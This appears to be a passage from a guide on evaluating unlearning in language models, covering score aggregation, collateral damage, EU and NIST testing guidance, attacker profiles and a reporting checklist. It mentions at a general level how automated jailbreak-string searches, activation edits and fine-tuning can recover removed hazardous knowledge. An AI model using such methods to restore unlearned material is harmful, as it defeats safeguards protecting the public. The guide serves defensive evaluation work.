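Developers often combine several results into one score to choose between models. When Fan and colleagues averaged multiple-choice and free-text results, methods like RMU generally had the best balance of forgetting and general ability. But these methods were generally more vulnerable than NPO and similar methods to an automated search for jailbreak strings. A developer who chose an API model by the average might end up with one that had a weakness customers could exploit. The jailbreak score alone would be a poor guide too, because Fan and colleagues suspect that NPO resisted the search partly because it had damaged the model's ability to write.

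The developer should set a separate pass mark for each thing that matters and require the model to meet them all, because a very good score on general knowledge can offset a dangerous leak in an average. A combined score is still useful for choosing settings during development, when the developer can fix a mistake with another run.

### Damage to the rest of the model

General benchmarks can miss damage if they are all multiple choice. In the comparison by Fan and colleagues, NPO did about as well as RMU on such tests but much worse on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, and GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems. DPO, a refusal-based method, was not clearly better than NPO and related methods on general knowledge, but it stayed close to the original model on IFEval and GSM8K. A developer whose customers want written answers should therefore include written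 tasks in the evaluation.

The most likely damage is to closely related knowledge, and what counts as related depends on the use:

- After removing hazardous biology, the developer should test ordinary virology and medicine, including harmless questions that contain words from the forget set. Shankar and colleagues cite work by Dang and colleagues in which such words acted like backdoor triggers and made the model's answers worse.
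- After removing a novel's wording, the developer should test whether the model can still discuss the plot and quote books that are out of copyright.
- After deleting a person's record, the developer should test facts about colleagues and relatives, as well as facts about the person that other documents in the retain set support. Shankar and colleagues call the loss of such facts over-erasure.

Fluency needs a separate test on questions about the forgotten material. In one example from Fan and colleagues, NPO and RMU models both picked a wrong option on a WMDP question, as intended, but wrote nonsense when asked to answer in words. An API provider may accept nonsense in response to requests about weapons, but it is a more serious problem after a deletion request, because nonsense about one person suggests that the developer removed their data.

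Quantising an unlearned model can damage it further in a way that looks like better unlearning. Fan and colleagues found that quantisation reduced both hazard scores and general ability in models unlearned with RMU-type and refusal-based methods, and that general ability fell more.

### What official guidance asks of evaluators

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a voluntary way to comply with parts of the AI Act. Its safety chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies only to the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies, so most published unlearning experiments involve models far less advanced than those it covers. The chapter is still a useful standard for a careful test.

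Under the code, companies must set measurable criteria for acceptable risk and leave a safety margin, partly in case evaluators failed to bring out everything the model can do. Evaluators must be at least as skilled as the relevant misusers at getting results from the model. They must also test safeguards against jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, to an extent that depends on how much the company relies on them.

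Under the code, evaluators should get much more than text-only access where appropriate, including activations, gradients, logits and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. For an unlearned model, that would naturally include the original model from before unlearning. The code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and it generally requires qualified outside evaluators as well as the company's own.

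For open weights, the code requires safeguards robust enough for the way the company plans to release the model. The company's duty to protect the weights from theft ends once it publishes them, so any test of resistance to fine-tuning has to come before publication.

NIST's draft, which is also voluntary, asks developers to give testers a fixed goal and to compare the testers' skills, time and resources with those of a real attacker. If the testers have less, the developer can compensate by giving them more access or an easier task. NIST recommends testing the model at every level of access an attacker might have, and with and without its safeguards.

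NIST's draft guidelines on misuse risk list unlearning among possible safeguards and warn that developers have very few ways to withdraw a model once its weights are widely available. The draft suggests offering the model through an API first. This can reveal prompts that draw out the unlearned information, but it shows little about whether fine-tuning can restore it unless the API allows fine-tuning. NIST revised the draft partly to make it more useful to developers of open models, according to the agency's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The consultation closed in March 2025, and the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* shows no final version.

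Neither document gives a numerical pass mark for unlearning. A developer can follow both and still choose a weak mark, which is a good reason to publish the mark and the argument for it.

### Standard profiles of attackers

Developers who say they tested against "a skilled attacker" may mean very different people. Zhang proposes rating attackers by level on six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the subject, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money, and time. Developers would set these levels before testing, much as medical researchers publish an analysis plan before a trial. Zhang considers this most urgent for models with open weights.

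Most of these attributes can be translated into test settings. Technical skill affects whether the attacker only writes prompts or also alters activations. An attacker who knows biology can recognise a correct answer among 100 replies and collect better training data. Money and time limit the number of queries, training steps and repeated runs.

The six attributes don't include access to the model. That hardly matters for open weights, since everyone has full access, but a developer testing an API would need to add it. The profile would also need changes for copyright and privacy, because Zhang designed it for weapons and cyberattacks. For example, a journalist trying to find out whether a chatbot knows a politician's medical history doesn't need a laboratory or an organisation.

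### A reporting checklist

- The exact claim, the model version, and whether the tests included the service's filters.
- The adversary's goal, access, skills and budget, including queries, data, training steps and computation.
- The metric, how the grader decides what counts as a leak, and the grader's known error rate.
- The reference model's score under the same attack, or the reason there isn't one.
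- The pass mark, the date the developer set it, and any later changes.
- Every attack tried, including those that failed, and the number of settings and seeds for each.
- The average and worst results, with confidence intervals and the number of different prompts.
- General ability, related harmless knowledge and fluency, each with its own score.
- The uses for which the developer has not tested the model.
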